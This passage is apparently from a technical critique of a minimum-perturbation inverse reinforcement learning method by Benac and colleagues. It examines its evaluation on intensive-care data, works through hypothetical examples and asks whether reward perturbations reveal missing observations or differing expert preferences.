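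The gains in accuracy are less impressive than they look, because the method predicts the same actions it used to fit z_n. The intensive-care data cover 1,684 stays with about 59 decisions each, while the method has 120 adjustable numbers for each stay (30 points times four possible treatments), although the penalties stop it from using most of them freely. A stricter test, which Benac and colleagues do not report, would fit z_n to the first half of a stay and predict the second half. They also used a single set of demonstrations for each experiment and gave no error bars, so the difference between 1.2 and 1.1 has no clear meaning.

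The comparison between intensive-care records is the most convincing result. All three rows cover the same patients, clinicians and decisions, so the clinicians' mistakes and preferences cannot explain why the size of the perturbations falls from 13.66 to 5.63. Most of that change must come from which features were recorded. Adding weak predictors to the time hardly reduced the size, which suggests that adding variables does not by itself shrink the perturbations. Anyone with a similar dataset can repeat this check by hiding a variable known to matter and measuring how much the perturbations grow.

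### Which of the three examples it would catch

If each pass of the parked van is a separate episode, minimum-perturbation IRL would detect the effect of the missing pedestrian. For example, to make every recorded action 95 per cent likely at temperature 1, it would have to change the reward by 4.33 on passes where the driver brakes and by 1.56 on the others. These changes would alert the designer to a problem with the record. But the first phase has already given parked vans a false penalty of 2.51, which remains because the second phase freezes the shared reward.

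This test would not catch the traveller's detour. Her z_n stays the same throughout a trip, and the policy depends only on z_n and the recorded state, so the model has to give her the same action probabilities on both visits to the junction, even though she acts differently each time. If the designer adds the step number to the record, ordinary IRL in the first phase explains both choices with a spurious bonus. That leaves nothing for the second phase to explain, so the average size of z is close to zero.

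Benac and colleagues argue that a fixed z_n loses nothing as long as it can encode everything the expert saw. This is true only if the recorded state shows when the expert used each piece of information. Their cancer and intensive-care records meet this condition because they include the time. Even then, a small perturbation shows only that the recorded states predict the demonstrator's actions well. They also do so when every demonstrator seeks the same information at the same moment, so a small perturbation doesn't show that the demonstrator knew what the learner assumed.

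The listener falls between these two cases. Even with the step number in the record, the number of listens varies between episodes, so the perturbations would have to encode when she stopped. They would show that something is missing, but the first phase would still have fitted a reward for listening by assuming she knew where the tiger was.

### Were the experts close to optimal?

Benac and colleagues keep one shared reward. They attribute the variation it doesn't explain to missing observations because they assume that the experts acted almost optimally. But each z_n in their formula is a change to the reward in one episode, so it could equally describe an expert who wanted something different that day. Other IRL methods explain such variation by inferring several experts or several reward functions.

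In the treatment example, the doctors may be responding to the unrecorded blood pressure, a quarter of the doctors may prefer Treatment A for every patient, or all of them may choose A at random a quarter of the time. With one decision per patient and no record of who made it, all three explanations give the same data and the same perturbations.

More detailed records can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose each patient comes back three times, sees a different doctor each time, and has the same blood pressure throughout. If blood pressure explains the choices, every patient gets the same treatment at all four appointments. If the doctors choose at random, only 32 per cent of patients get the same treatment every time. If some doctors prefer A, the treatment depends on the doctor rather than the patient, and a few doctors prescribe A to everyone they see.

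Persistent errors are harder to rule out. A wrong note in a patient's file could lead every doctor to make the same mistake at every appointment, and their decisions would look as if they all knew something the researcher did not. Someone would have to check the file, or give the doctors the correct information and see whether they change the treatment.
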